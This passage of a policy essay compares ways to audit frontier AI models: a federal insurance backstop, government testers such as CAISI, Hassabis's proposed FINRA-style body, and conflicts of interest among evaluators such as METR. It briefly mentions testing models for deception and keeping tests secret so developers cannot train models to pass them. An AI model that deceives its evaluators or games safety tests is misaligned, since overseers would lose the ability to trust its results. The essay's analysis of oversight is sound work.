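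- **A federal backstop.** CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* wants Congress to prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents, which would help insurers set prices.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, also wants governments to license IVOs. Freedman and Hadfield have argued that insurers need trusted assessments before they can cover frontier AI, so insurance may be less of an alternative to IVOs than AI Frontiers suggests. The two could be combined if insurers hired the verifiers. This would keep the expertise Freedman hopes a market will build, but developers would no longer choose their own auditors.

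### Testing by the government

A government tester has no fees to lose if it fails a model. It may also have secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, which a private auditor would not normally see. CAISI already tests models, and Amodei has called for an agency with much more power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, because the agency could block a model's release from its first day.

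Recent events give some reason to worry about political pressure. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration had replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Nobody gave a reason for Chris Fall's resignation in July, but observers believed CAISI had lost influence in a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI.

In June 2026, the government also used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, initially limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. No private auditor could have forced either company to restrict its models.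 But if officials can make such decisions without published standards, a developer has good reason to seek their favor, much as it might look for a lenient auditor if it could choose its own.

How soon an agency can test a model depends mostly on its staff. A developer that loses $5 million for each week of delay would lose $50 million if it had to wait ten weeks for an overworked agency to begin testing. Congress could pay for more testers, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in return for a period of public service, as intelligence agencies have done to recruit people who could earn more elsewhere. States would find hiring even harder because, as Irwin notes, they have smaller budgets.

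Governments can also combine their own testing with private audits. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Transformer that they were working on a bill that would have the government do some of the testing until there were enough IVOs. They had not released the text by mid-November. An agency that had done its own testing would be better at recognizing a poor private audit later, unless its best testers all left to join the IVOs.

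### A standards body paid for by the industry

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body to test frontier models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

Hassabis writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for expert staff and computing power. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, then test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that affect national security.

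At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States, wherever it was made. Thirty days is much less than the 12 weeks in the example of a thorough audit, although a permanent body could prepare its tests in advance. The body would at first consult developers about the tests and later write secret tests of its own, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the danger became serious enough.

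Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board, and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. The plan quickly won support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks preferred it to direct regulation. Kahn also described a Bloomberg report that the administration was reviewing a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor.

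An obvious objection to a single tester is that the companies it tests would pay it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. Unlike the banks, which could switch agencies, developers would have no other tester to use. Scholl's prediction about a marketplace therefore does not apply directly, and car inspections in Chile suggest that a single tester can be stricter than competing ones.

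Competing companies can still share an interest in easy tests. FINRA's critics think something similar has happened among stockbrokers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favoring the firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules.

SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms as high-risk in the first year it could do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 should have been. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it may have a commercial interest in finding fault with brokers, and its count depends on its own reading of public records. Still, Bennett's criticism is credible because he used to run the department he criticized.

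An independent majority on the board would help but might not be enough. FINRA already has more public governors than industry representatives, and Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that public members' conflicts of interest can gradually change a board's priorities. They would separate writing standards from testing, and guarantee access to models that companies use only internally. They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a valuable target for spies.

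Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objected mainly to the system starting as voluntary. He wants a clear plan for making it compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards. Without a deadline, developers could delay the compulsory stage by continuing to question whether the tests are good enough.

A single body would also lose the variety of methods that supporters of IVOs want. If its tests missed a danger, there would be no competing verifier to catch it. Hassabis suggests encouraging outside auditors to help develop and run the tests, which would restore some of that variety. Freedman and Hadfield, writing in Fortune, praised the FRONTIER Act for creating oversight outside the developers instead of an industry-run body. But Fathom considers it an open question whether to have a single IVO or a competitive market, so its position is closer to Hassabis's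 than Freedman and Hadfield's contrast suggests.

### Evaluators' ties to AI companies and effective altruism

Even if someone else paid for audits, the same people would be qualified to do them, and many of them know one another. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also objected to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

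Much of the criticism has focused on METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. People at AI companies and in AI safety said the research community has always been small and former employees are well suited to testing frontier models.

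METR's reply about timing answers the most direct charge, that an investigator's spouse was helping to govern OpenAI during the investigation. Its reply about money needs a small qualification because METR used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits. METR also admitted that concern about future access affected its drafting, which is better evidence of a problem than anyone's marriage or previous job. Stronger rights of access would address that concern, but it would remain if METR were replaced by auditors who had no personal ties to OpenAI and still needed its permission.

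An evaluator with friends or shares at an AI company might be too easy on it or harder on its rivals, while one who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe might be too strict. Publishing the evidence behind a finding would help with these biases, because other experts could check it.

Other potential auditors have different conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large technology and defense contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Eric Syphard, its head of AI, criticizes many existing evaluations for focusing on performance and neglecting problems such as how often a model writes insecure software. Such a contractor may have no ties to effective altruism, but it has to please its clients. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. These developers would have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but a company could hardly trust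 a competitor to keep its secrets or judge it fairly.

Banning everyone with a connection to an AI company would make the shortage of auditors worse, as the administration may have found when it rejected Burns. Narrower rules could deal with the most serious conflicts. One rule, stricter than what Brundage and colleagues suggest, would bar anyone who owns shares in a company from auditing it until they have sold them, which Tech Policy Press notes can take some time. Tech Policy Press also warns about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Auditors could be required to wait a year or two before accepting such a job. Nguyen and colleagues also want stable careers in evaluation, so that fewer auditors would hope for jobs at the companies they audit.
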